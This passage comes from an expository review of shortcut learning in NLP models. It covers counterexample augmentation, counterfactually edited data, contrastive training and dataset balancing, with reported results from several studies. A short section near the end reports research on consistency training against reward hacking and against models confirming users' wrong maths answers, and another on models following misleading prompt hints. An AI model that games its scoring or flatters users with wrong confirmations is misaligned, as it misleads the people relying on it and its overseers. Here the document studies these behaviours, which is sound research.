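The first three rules all average 50% accuracy, so overall accuracy would not distinguish them. A model that uses only the cue answers 1 equally often for cue-only sequences and sequences with both features. The correct answers for these two types are opposite, so the model's accuracies on them must add up to 100%. The same is true of intended-only sequences and sequences with neither feature.

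Counterexamples to the cue come in two kinds. A cue-only counterexample contains a 2 but lacks the intended feature, and its label is 0. An intended-only counterexample has the intended feature but no 2, and its label is 1. For the overlap rule in NLI, a cue-only counterexample is a non-entailed hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise, which a template can produce. An intended-only counterexample is an entailed hypothesis that shares few words with the premise, which a person usually has to write. Most augmentation studies up to 2020 added cue-only examples, such as the subject-object swaps of Min and colleagues.

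Jha and colleagues added between 0 and 100,000 counterexamples of each kind, in ten different amounts. For each intended feature, they trained about three models on each of the 100 combinations of amounts, for a total of 1,191 models across all features. They then fitted a regression for each of the four accuracies, controlling for label balance and total training size. The coefficients below are on a standardised scale, and each corresponds to a roughly thirtyfold increase in the number of counterexamples.

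| Added examples | Cue-only accuracy | Intended-only accuracy | Accuracy with both | Accuracy with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-only | +0.37 | +0.03 (p = 0.25) | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| Intended-only | −0.14 | +0.46 | +0.28 | −0.72 |

Cue-only counterexamples made the models better at sequences like the added ones but, averaged over the four features, had no reliable effect on intended-only accuracy. In a second regression that treated the features separately, Jha and colleagues found that cue-only counterexamples did raise intended-only accuracy for the easier features, but raised cue-only accuracy three to five times as much. For the hardest feature, the counterexamples did not raise intended-only accuracy (−0.05, p = 0.17).

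### From one cue-based rule to another

The regressions fit straight lines, but some accuracies fell before they rose, most clearly when intended-only counterexamples were added. With none of these, the models followed the first rule in the table. Adding up to about 2,000 (1% of the base data) raised accuracy on intended-only sequences and on sequences with both features, while accuracy on the other two kinds stayed flat or fell. The models were moving towards "always 1", since they still answered 1 when a 2 was present and now did so more often when there was no 2.

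During this first phase, accuracy rose on sequences with only the intended feature and fell by the same amount on sequences with neither feature, as it must if a model uses only the cue. Beyond about 2,000 counterexamples, accuracy rose on all four types of sequence together. A rule based on the cue alone can't produce that, so the models must have begun to use the intended feature.

Cue-only counterexamples gave a similar but noisier pattern. In the second phase, intended-only accuracy rose much more slowly, and for the two hardest features it never became high, even though the other three accuracies reached 100%. A model would get these scores if it answered 1 only when both the cue and the intended feature were present. That rule makes no errors on training data without intended-only examples, so the training loss does not favor using the intended feature alone.

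HANS would not detect such a rule either. All of its hypotheses consist of words from their premises, so a model that required both word overlap and the right meaning for entailment could score 100%. But the problem is probably less severe for NLI than for the number sequences. Only 2,158 of the roughly 131,000 entailments in MultiNLI's training set have full overlap, so a model already learns from the rest that entailment doesn't require it.

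When the intended feature was the hardest one, a pair of neighbouring duplicates, the models could stop relying on the cue without learning the intended feature. Jha and colleagues measured the mutual information between each feature and the model's answer, which is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if the feature determines the answer. When the training data had as many cue-only sequences as sequences with both features, the value was close to 0 for the cue but far below 1 for the duplicates. Only models that also trained on many intended-only examples came close to the right rule. For the easiest feature, one cue-only sequence for every 10,000 sequences with both was enough.

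The effect of each kind of counterexample also depended on how many of the other kind there were. For the hardest feature, when there were ten or fewer intended-only examples, no number of cue-only examples improved intended-only accuracy. When intended-only examples made up around 1% of the training data, adding cue-only examples could make models worse. Jha and colleagues suspect that these models had learned other patterns, such as particular pairs of numbers, that predicted the label in training but not on the test set. They did not test this, but such a pattern would be a second shortcut, like the ones that restricted models sometimes learn.

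They also call their account of the decision rules informal, since they inferred the rules from accuracies. Because the base set always had 200,000 sequences, the experiment can't show whether the shift between phases depends on the number of counterexamples (about 2,000) or on their share (about 1%).

### Pretrained models

A pretrained model might need fewer counterexamples because it has already learned a lot about language. Lovering and colleagues tested this with the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 20 datasets, each with its own combination of cue and intended feature.

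In one experiment, the intended feature was subject-verb agreement, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. Changing *wound* to *wounds* breaks the agreement but keeps the cue, producing a cue-only counterexample. Each training set had about 2,000 sentences, and the share of counterexamples ranged from 0% to 50%.

For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues divided the MDL of the cue by the MDL of the intended feature, so a higher ratio means the intended feature is easier to learn relative to the cue. They then looked for the smallest share of counterexamples a model needed to perform almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99). Models needed fewer counterexamples when the ratio was higher. The rank correlation between the ratio and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2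 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). When the intended feature was easier than the cue, models could learn the right rule without any counterexamples.

When there was no competing cue, BERT and T5 could learn every intended feature with over 99% accuracy. An easy cue can therefore keep a model from using a feature it is able to learn. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not get a model to use a feature unless pretraining has already made it easy enough to extract. Their evidence is a correlation, though, since they didn't change how easy a feature was to extract and test whether the model's behaviour changed. Sentences with the intended feature but without the cue are also hard to write, and their language tests had none, so a model that required both the feature and the cue would have got a perfect score.

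MDL also depends on the network and how one measures it. When Lovering and colleagues repeated the number experiment with a slightly different network, matching first and last numbers became the hardest feature, at about 398,000 bits instead of 120,000. A low MDL for the cue also doesn't always mean that more counterexamples are necessary. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) reports that in question answering, shortcuts that were easier to learn needed a smaller share of counterexamples. For harder shortcuts, such as looking for words that appear in both the question and the passage, changing the share of counterexamples was not enough.

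### Learning from rare counterexamples

Ordinary training sets already contain some counterexamples, and pretrained models make better use of them. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. They also trained models to recognise paraphrases among questions from Quora and tested them on PAWS, a challenge set of sentence pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning.

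| Model | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 50% | 41% |
| BERT, base size | 63% | 36% |
| BERT, large | 71% | 40% |
| RoBERTa, base size | 74% | 43% |
| RoBERTa, large | 77% | 40% |

To find out where the improvement on HANS came from, Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment examples with the most word overlap from MultiNLI. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. The models had therefore learned from counterexamples in MultiNLI, and pretraining alone had not taught them to ignore overlap.

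The training set contains few of these counterexamples. Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailments with full overlap, about 0.2% of the set, while McCoy and colleagues counted 261. Pairs with partial overlap probably helped too, since they make up 6.4% of the data, or about 25,000 pairs. Still, the pretrained models began to improve on HANS with a much smaller share of full-overlap counterexamples than the 1% at which Jha and colleagues' network began to use the intended feature. If pretraining makes the grammar of a sentence easier to extract, this fits the finding that models need fewer counterexamples to learn easier features.

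Pretraining barely improved accuracy on PAWS, although the Quora data contain 247 similar counterexamples. PAWS pairs are harder than HANS pairs. In one PAWS pair, the first question is "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the second swaps *poor* and *rich*. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%. The number of counterexamples a dataset needs therefore depends on the intended feature as well as the cue.

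Counterexamples also take longer to learn than other examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Someone who stops training when the in-distribution score levels off may therefore conclude too early that the counterexamples have failed.

Adding data from related tasks can help a model learn from the counterexamples it already has. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on the Quora questions together with NLI data, its accuracy on PAWS rose from 36% to 46%. Accuracy fell to 38% when they removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, erasing most of the gain. Removing 228 random examples instead lowered it only to 44%.

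The amount of pretraining also seems to matter. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned on data that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. The models came to prefer the grammatical rule only after pretraining on a large amount of text.

### When augmentation promotes a hard feature

*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) gives a more favourable view of augmentation, proving that it can make a network learn features it would otherwise miss. In the paper's mathematical model, each of the n training examples contains one of K intended features, plus random noise of strength σ that is unique to that example. A network can classify an example correctly by learning its feature or by memorising its noise.

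Early in training, the network's response g to feature k grows at a rate of about

g′(t) = ρ_k · g(t)^(q−1),

where ρ_k is the share of examples with that feature and q is a constant of at least 3 that depends on the network. The time it takes to learn the feature is therefore proportional to 1/ρ_k. Memorising an example takes time proportional to n/σ^q. If we ignore constants, the network learns the feature first only if

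ρ_k > σ^q / n.

Suppose n is 10,000 and σ^q is 100, so the threshold is 1%. If a feature occurs in only ten examples, or 0.1%, the network memorises those ten instead of learning the feature. It then classifies the whole training set correctly, so the loss produces little further learning.

Shen and colleagues augment the data by turning each example into K examples, one for each feature. With five features, each now has a 20% share, and the threshold falls to 0.2% because there are five times as many examples. They proved that, under their assumptions, the network then learns all the features and makes almost no errors on new examples. Without augmentation, its error rate is at least about half the combined share of the rare features.

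This is consistent with Jha and colleagues' results, because the features are hard to learn for different reasons. In Shen and colleagues' model, a feature is hard to learn because it is rare, and augmentation directly makes it more common. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, neighbouring duplicates were in half of the base sequences, but were hard to learn because the network needed many examples to detect them. Shen and colleagues' augmentation also adds examples of the neglected features, so it is more like adding intended-only counterexamples than cue-only ones. Adding intended-only counterexamples raised intended-only accuracy in Jha and colleagues' experiments too.

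Shen and colleagues also argue, without a full proof, that a network's response to a cue grows in proportion to the difference in how often the cue appears in the two classes. Cue-only counterexamples reduce this difference, which gives the network more time to learn other features. The paper's proofs cover a two-layer network under restrictive conditions, with augmentation that balances the features perfectly. Nobody can balance ordinary text this way without knowing what all the features are.

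An image experiment suggests that augmentation can weaken a cue even without counterexamples. Shen and colleagues added a row of random pixels to the upper half of cat pictures and the lower half of dog pictures. Moving the row up or down by as much as two pixels in each pass through the data improved accuracy on clean pictures, even when the row always stayed in the half that indicated the label. The row was as predictive as before but harder to learn. Augmentation can also strengthen a cue. In *MODELDIFF*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) found that overlaying a spider web on random pictures raised average confidence in the label "spider" by 11 percentage points in models trained with random cropping and flipping, but by only 1 point in models trained without them.

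### Large language models

No one seems to have directly replicated Jha and colleagues' experiment with large language models. The closest recent study is *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* by Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in which the cue is a hint in the prompt, such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answer with and without the hint. One of their four methods, which works much like data augmentation, fine-tunes the model on questions with a hint, using its own answers to the same questions without the hint as targets.

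With all four methods, Gemma became much less likely to follow wrong hints after this training, but correct hints lost about as much influence. Gupta and colleagues also tried using the correct answers as targets, which should reward the model for following a correct hint, but this mostly weakened the effect on both kinds of hint. The models had learned to give hints less weight rather than to judge when a hint was right. The parallel with Jha and colleagues is loose, because a model that can't answer a question by itself may have no way to tell a correct hint from a wrong one.

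The effect of the training also depended on the position of the hint, which always came before the question in the training examples. When the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, Llama followed wrong hints more often after the augmentation-like training than before it. Varying the hint's position during training fixed this but halved the benefit for hints at the beginning.

Gupta and colleagues consider reinforcement learning a more promising way to preserve the benefit of useful hints. Qian Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not they matched the hint. Those models still performed well when the hint was right.

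## How edited examples can introduce new biases

An edit that changes the label gives a model evidence that the changed words matter, but it also makes the unchanged words look irrelevant, even if they matter too. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The premise entails "The two children near the lady are eating something", and changing *eating* to *drinking* makes this a contradiction. The other words now appear once with each label, so a simple classifier based on word counts would give weight only to the verbs. It would then fail on "The three children near the lady are eating something", which contradicts the premise because there are two children, not three.

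In Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's edited film reviews, *horror* lost its link to the label in the same way. That was useful, because genre is only a cue for sentiment. To do NLI, however, a model needs to understand numbers.

### A model of incomplete edits

Joshi and He analysed the problem with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has intended features x_r, whose relation to the label never changes, and cues x_s, whose relation to the label may be different in new data:

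x_r = y·μ_r + noise, and x_s = y·μ_s + noise.

The vectors μ_r and μ_s are the average feature values when the label is +1, and the noise is Gaussian. The model predicts the label as w·x and chooses the weights w by least squares. With unlimited training data, the solution is

w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ μ,

where μ joins μ_r and μ_s into one vector. Both kinds of feature follow the label in the same way, so both get weight. The ideal weights are those that least squares would choose from x_r alone, with zeros for the cues.

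An edit shifts an example's features and flips its label. The shift in x_r that makes the new label most likely is −2y·μ_r, the difference between the average x_r for the new label and the average for the old one. The cues don't change, so they still fit the old label. When the original and edited examples are combined, the cues are uncorrelated with the label, so least squares gives exactly the ideal weights.

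Suppose there are two groups of intended features, x_r1 and x_r2, and the editors change only the first. The second group keeps its old values when the label flips, as the cues do. Both end up uncorrelated with the label, so the model gives both a weight of zero.

Whether a model trained on edited examples is better than one trained on ordinary data depends on how much of the intended signal the edits cover. Joshi and He compare the two in Proposition 1, assuming noise of unit variance, μ_r and μ_s of length 1, and a test set in which the cues are unrelated to the label. They measure error as the average squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the ideal model. The model trained on ordinary data has an error of 1/6.

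Let a be the squared length of μ_r1, which is the share of the intended signal that the edits cover. According to the proposition, incomplete edits are worse than no edits if a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77. But the proof in the paper's appendix omits a term for the correlation between the edited and unedited features, which arises because both follow the label. With that term included, the error after incomplete edits is

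1/2 − a/(1 + a),

and this is above 1/6 only if a is below 1/2. The qualitative conclusion still holds. With five equally strong intended features, for example, editing two of them gives an error of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for no edits, while editing three gives 0.13.

The threshold also depends on the test. If the cues predicted the wrong label as reliably as they had predicted the right one in training, the ordinary model's error would be 7/18, and incomplete edits would be worse only if a were below 1/8. Edits that cover little of the task can therefore help on a challenge set that reverses the cue but do harm on a test where the cue is uninformative.

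### Training on one type of edit

To test whether this happens with real edits, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's edited SNLI pairs by type of edit. The three types with enough examples for training were word replacements that keep the part of speech ("lexical" edits, such as *swimming* to *running*), insertions, and replacements of a short phrase. For each type, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of that type, and compared it with RoBERTa fine-tuned on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. The table shows accuracy on test pairs with each type of edit.

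| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Lexical edits | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase edits | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on lexical edits or on insertions gave the best results on test examples with the same type of edit, but worse results than training on ordinary data for most other types. Training on phrase edits generalized better to other types, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that includes many single-word changes.

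Some of these results depend on which pairs were in the training set. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples, models trained on insertions were again worse than the ordinary ones on lexical edits (71.1% against 75.1%) and much worse on negation. But models trained on lexical edits now beat the ordinary ones on all six types of edit. The harm also mostly disappeared when the training set had 7,000 pairs and only 10% of them were edits, because the ordinary pairs kept the other features informative.

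Results were similarly mixed on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. Replacing 683 of its 9,427 training questions with lexical edits raised accuracy on all five types of edit in the test. Replacing them with negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but slightly lowered it on lexical and phrase edits.

Joshi and He started with insertions only and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the training set at 1,400 pairs. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the number of edit types increased.

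### Edits that strengthen an old cue

Edits can also reinforce a cue that was already in the data. Adding *not* is often the easiest way to turn an entailment into a contradiction, and a worker who does this repeatedly produces more contradictions with negation words. Joshi and He found that most original hypotheses with *no*, *not* or *n't* were already contradictions, and that the edited pairs made the imbalance worse. Edited pairs also had a higher share of entailments among hypotheses that took over 90% of their words from the premise.

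Models trained on edited data did worse on examples with misleading negation than models trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI. One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to MultiNLI hypotheses, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. Models trained on edited data scored 49.6% on it, compared with 57.5% for those trained on ordinary SNLI. On real MultiNLI pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but are not contradictions, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%. Both kinds of model scored below 10% on the HANS non-entailments, so the edits did not remove the overlap shortcut either.

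Editing can make one word in the hypothesis more informative about the label even though, as Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis does much worse on edited data. The classifier uses every word in the hypothesis, so its accuracy can fall if most words become less informative while one becomes more so.

Other researchers have found the same problem with negation. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) report in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* that RoBERTa was less accurate on the "false is not true" test when trained on both the original pairs and the edits than when trained on the originals alone. In *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), edited data lowered accuracy on a negation test by about 6 points for BERT and 7 for RoBERTa, compared with the same amount of ordinary data.

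### Are edits worth more than new examples?

Adding edited examples to a dataset also makes it larger, so an improvement doesn't show that edited examples help more than ordinary ones would. To separate the effect of editing from that of size, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on 1,700 original SNLI pairs, on those pairs plus all their edits (8,300 in total), and on random samples of 8,300 ordinary pairs. On MultiNLI, the model trained with edits did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than those trained on ordinary pairs.

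The researchers suspect that a lack of variety is the cause, because a minimal edit repeats most of the original text. They counted the different words and phrases in each training set.

| Length of phrase | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 originals and edits | 1,700 originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Two words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| Three words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
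| Four words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The edits made the training set almost five times as large but only doubled the number of four-word phrases. The counts fit the explanation but don't prove it, because Huang and colleagues did not vary the number of phrases separately.

Joshi and He found that training on edited data gave better results on MultiNLI than training on ordinary SNLI data when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, but worse results when it was larger. A larger sample of ordinary text covers more of the intended features, while more edits may just repeat the same few kinds of change. On BoolQ, adding more edited questions lowered performance on questions from another dataset.

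The effect of edited data also depends on the pretrained model. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on edited data and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He had expected this because Tu and colleagues found that better pretrained models learn more from the rare counterexamples in ordinary data.

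Even if an edit teaches a model no more than a new example does, it may still be the better choice if it costs less. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this trade-off on BoolQ. Workers changed a question by a few words so that its answer flipped, and they kept making new versions until a trained RoBERTa became unsure of the answer. This turned 4,000 original questions into 17,000. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r, then C original questions with c − 1 edits each cost

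b = C × (1 + (c − 1) × r).

Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated that a new one would cost about $0.60, or three times as much. At those prices, a budget for 1,500 new questions could instead buy 750 originals and three edits of each, for a total of 3,000 questions. Their results suggest that RoBERTa would then do about 10% better on questions edited by experts and 5% better on questions from a different dataset. Edits were worth buying when they cost at most about 60% as much as new questions. When the two cost the same, the number of edits per original made no difference on two of the three tests.

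Huang and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers take about as long to edit an NLI example as to write a new one. They conclude that there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data under the usual procedures.

### The case for edited data

The strongest evidence in favour of edits comes from sentiment analysis. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, start from a different linear model, in which one intended feature x₁ causes the label and a cue x₂ is correlated with x₁ because the two share a cause. If the model observes x₁ perfectly, least squares ignores the cue. If it observes x₁ with random error, the cue provides extra information about the true value and gets some of the weight. When all the other variances and coefficients in their formula are 1 and the error has variance v, the weights are

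w₁ = 3/(3 + 2v) and w₂ = v/(3 + 2v).

With no error in x₁, the weights on x₁ and the cue x₂ are 1 and 0. With v = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as v grows they approach 0 and 0.5. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network's imperfect representation of the text has a similar effect. An edit sets x₁ directly and leaves x₂ unchanged, which breaks the link between the cue and the label, so the cue doesn't help the model predict the label even when its representation of x₁ is noisy.

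If the words that editors change carry the intended feature, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a model rely more on other cues and do especially badly on text from other sources. Replacing the unedited words instead should hurt performance on that text less, or even improve it. An experiment with 1,700 film reviews tested these predictions.

| Model and words replaced | Change on IMDb | Change on Yelp |
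|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, edited words | −11 points | −29 points |
| Linear classifier, unedited words | −10 points | +1.5 points |
| BERT, edited words | −18 points | −31 points |
| BERT, unedited words | −16 points | −14 points |

The results fit the prediction, though BERT's results fit only its weaker form. They are more impressive because the reviews contain many more unedited words than edited ones. The pattern did not appear when the researchers instead chose words by a model's attention or by the words' influence on its output.

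They also ran an experiment on SNLI, replacing words that people had marked as the reason for the label. This lowered accuracy on matched MultiNLI from 76% to 53%, while replacing the other words lowered it only to 71%. This is weaker evidence because they used only pairs with at least ten marked words, which, as they point out, meant that the first replacement changed more of the text in many pairs.

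Human edits also worked better than those of four programs that rewrite a review to reverse its sentiment. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 83% when trained with human edits, 78% with the best program's edits, and 80% with original reviews only. On tweets, the scores were 83%, 79% and 73%, respectively.

All this shows that the edited words matter. Joshi and He don't dispute that, but they object that other words matter too. Kaushik and colleagues' linear model assumes a single intended feature, so an edit can't miss any others. This assumption may be closer to the truth for sentiment, where many words express the same opinion, than for NLI, where an inference can depend on a verb, a number or word order.

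### Varied edits, looser edits and training on pairs

The obvious remedy is to collect more kinds of edit. Joshi and He suggest having a language model fill in different parts of a sentence and asking people to label the results. Qiu and colleagues trained T5 on SNLI pairs with one to four edits of each original. As they added edits, its average accuracy on five tests from outside SNLI rose from 58.6% to 64.5%, compared with 61.2% after training on 20,000 ordinary pairs. However, the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs, so the gain isn't due to variety alone.

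Adding more generated edits can make a model less accurate. In *CREST* (2023), adding edits equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved accuracy on all the outside datasets, but that accuracy started to fall when the share reached 85%. It recovered when the whole training set had edits, which the paper attributes to a well-chosen weight on the edited examples in the loss.

Another option is to let edits change more of the text. Training on Howard and colleagues' rewritten film reviews, which keep the topic but not the wording, gave the same accuracy on Amazon reviews as training on the same number of human edits (91.9%). On tweets, the human edits gave higher accuracy (80.3% against 78.7%). Rewrites that stayed closer to the original gave better results on Amazon reviews and tweets than freer ones, and dropping the requirement to keep the topic words lowered accuracy on nearly every test. The best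 amount of change seems to lie between a minimal edit and a new review. However, the labels were unreliable, as only about half of a sample of 50 rewrites from one version of the method had the intended sentiment.

Qiu and colleagues keep minimal edits but change how the model is trained. They first explain why ordinary training favours the edited words. Suppose a model's score for an example is w_r·x_r + w_c·x_c, where x_r is the part that the edit changes and x_c is the part it leaves alone. The original and the edited version have different labels but the same x_c, so changing w_c shifts both scores by the same amount, and only w_r can separate them.

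Their method, PairCFR, adds a contrastive loss, which compares the model's internal representations of different examples. For an example i and another example p with the same label, it is

−log [ exp(s_ip/τ) / (exp(s_ip/τ) + Σ_n exp(s_in/τ)) ],

averaged over all such p in the batch. Here, s is the similarity of two representations (the cosine of the angle between them), the sum runs over the examples n with a different label, and τ controls how strongly the loss separates the two groups. The loss is small when examples with the same label have similar representations and examples with different labels don't. PairCFR puts each original in the same batch as its edits, so the model has to separate them. But it must also separate the original from unrelated examples that differ from it throughout, and for these the unedited words are useful. The total loss is a weighted average of this and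 the usual classification loss.

The table shows accuracy after training on the same number of SNLI pairs. The average covers both parts of MultiNLI, as well as tests with added negations, spelling errors and misleading word overlap.

| Training | BERT, average | BERT, negation | RoBERTa, average | RoBERTa, negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 52.4% | 41.0% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Ordinary data, contrastive loss | 52.4% | 43.1% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
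| Edited data | 52.7% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 45.8% |
| Edited data, PairCFR | 55.6% | 39.2% | 66.8% | 55.2% |

PairCFR had the best average score with both models and recovered much of the accuracy that training on edited data had lost on negation. With RoBERTa, a contrastive loss on ordinary pairs and their back-translations gave more than half of PairCFR's advantage over ordinary training, without any edits. PairCFR did not recover all the accuracy lost to editing on SNLI, where BERT scored 75% with PairCFR and 79% with ordinary data.

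Very large batches reduced the method's benefit, probably because unrelated examples outnumbered the edited ones. Leaving neutral pairs out of the contrastive loss raised BERT's average from 53.9% to 55.6%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that neutral pairs have too little in common for a model to learn one pattern from them.

### Edits written by language models

Language models can also introduce patterns when they edit examples, such as the repeated *not* in Wang and colleagues' generated premises. Román Jaimes' edits change only the premise, so they add no new cues to the hypothesis, but rewriting premises in a regular way could still create a cue.

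Jin and colleagues tried having a language model decide which words were cues and which determined the label. This appeared to work less well than their usual method, a vote among classifiers trained on the task.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also addresses the risk that an edit changes more than intended, here in training data for models that score the answers of other language models. A language model edits an answer to improve or worsen one quality, such as accuracy, and is supposed to keep everything else the same. If the edits regularly alter some other cue as well, the scoring model can learn that cue instead. The proposed fix is to add pairs of answers labelled as ties. Many of these pairs match two different answers with a question that neither one addresses, so the scoring model has to treat the differences between them as unimportant.

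### Consistency training on a shortcut already learned

Consistency training, which Gupta and colleagues used against misleading hints, needs no new labels because it trains the model to match its own answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether the method removes flaws that a model already has. They created one such flaw, a shortcut, by fine-tuning open models on restaurant reviews that were positive if they mentioned "ambiance" and negative otherwise. They then applied one of seven kinds of consistency training and tested the models on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern.

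Five of the methods fine-tune a model on its own answers, for example by taking three answers and keeping the one it assigns the highest probability. The other two use pairs of prompts with and without a biasing cue. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and activation consistency training (ACT) trains it to have similar internal activations for both.

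Consistency training had no systematic effect on the shortcut, which weakened in 50% of 173 runs. BCT reduced reliance on it by 13 percentage points on average and ACT increased it by 10, but neither change was statistically significant with 20 runs each. One likely reason is that a model that rates a review as positive because it mentions ambiance will often repeat the mistake in the answers it trains on, whereas edited examples have labels from outside the model.

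The same methods usually reduced another flaw, reward hacking, in which a model exploits weaknesses in how its work is scored. But when Africa and Mani applied consistency training to models that already tended to confirm users' wrong answers to maths problems, it reduced this tendency in only 25% of runs and more often made it worse.

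## Why a dataset cannot be fully balanced

Edited examples can break one correlation while leaving others in place or strengthening them. Adding or deleting examples until no misleading correlation is left requires a way to tell which correlations are misleading. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a very strict criterion, under which every correlation between a single word and the label in a language task is misleading.

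Their reason is that the meaning of a text depends on how its words combine. *Amazing* appears mostly in positive film reviews, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its effect, so someone who understands English wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. For a task with k labels, their condition is

P(y | w) = 1/k

for every word w and every label y.

### Testing a single word

In a real dataset, the share of a label among the examples with a given word will differ a little from 1/k by chance. Gardner and colleagues test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain:

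z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of examples with the word, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ = 1/k.

If a word occurs in 100 examples of a three-label task and 60 of them are contradictions, z is (0.6 − 0.333)/0.047, or about 5.7. If it occurs in only 10 examples and 6 are contradictions, z is about 1.8. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so a few will have a high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a strict cut-off, equivalent to a z of about 5. Only the word with 100 examples passes it, although the share of contradictions is the same in both cases.

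Larger datasets therefore expose more correlations. A word whose examples are contradictions 60% of the time passes the cut-off after about 80 examples, while a word at 35%, barely above a third, passes after about 20,000.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the correlations. Gardner and colleagues imagine an annotator who thinks of an example, rejects it with probability r if it pairs a word with an unexpected label, and then thinks of another. With two labels, a fraction 1/(2 − r) of the examples containing the word end up with the expected label. If r is 0.5, that is 67%, however many examples the annotator writes. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if they all learned the same habit from the same instructions.

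In SNLI, the test picks out many common words that are slightly skewed toward one label, such as *for* and *to* (neutral) and *there* and *near* (entailment). To see whether a model uses such words, Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it single words. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-z words, by 15 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 8 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, though, so this doesn't show how much the words matter in a full sentence.

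A high z also doesn't mean that a correlation is strong. In SNLI, the formula gives a z of about 60 for *nobody is*, which occurs only with contradictions. It gives about 50 for *in the*, which is only slightly skewed towards contradictions, because that phrase is far more common. The statistic is still useful for screening, and *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* uses it to filter generated examples.

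### How edits would have to work

Gardner and colleagues use the same model to work out when edits remove a correlation. Take the edited examples that contain a certain word. Let s be the share whose label changed in the edit, and e the share in which the edit added the word. With two labels, the share that have the expected label is

[1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r).

This equals one half in only three cases: the original data had no bias (r = 0), the edits added every occurrence of the word (e = 1), or half of the edits changed the label (s = 1/2). Only the last is practical, so Gardner and colleagues advise editors to change the label about half the time, whichever words they edit.

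If r is 0.5 again, the word has the expected label in 67% of the original examples. Edits that keep the word and always change the label reduce this to 33%, which is an equal bias in the opposite direction. The two biases cancel out if the model also trains on the originals, as they did for *horror* in Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's reviews. The advice matters more when the model trains only on the edited examples.

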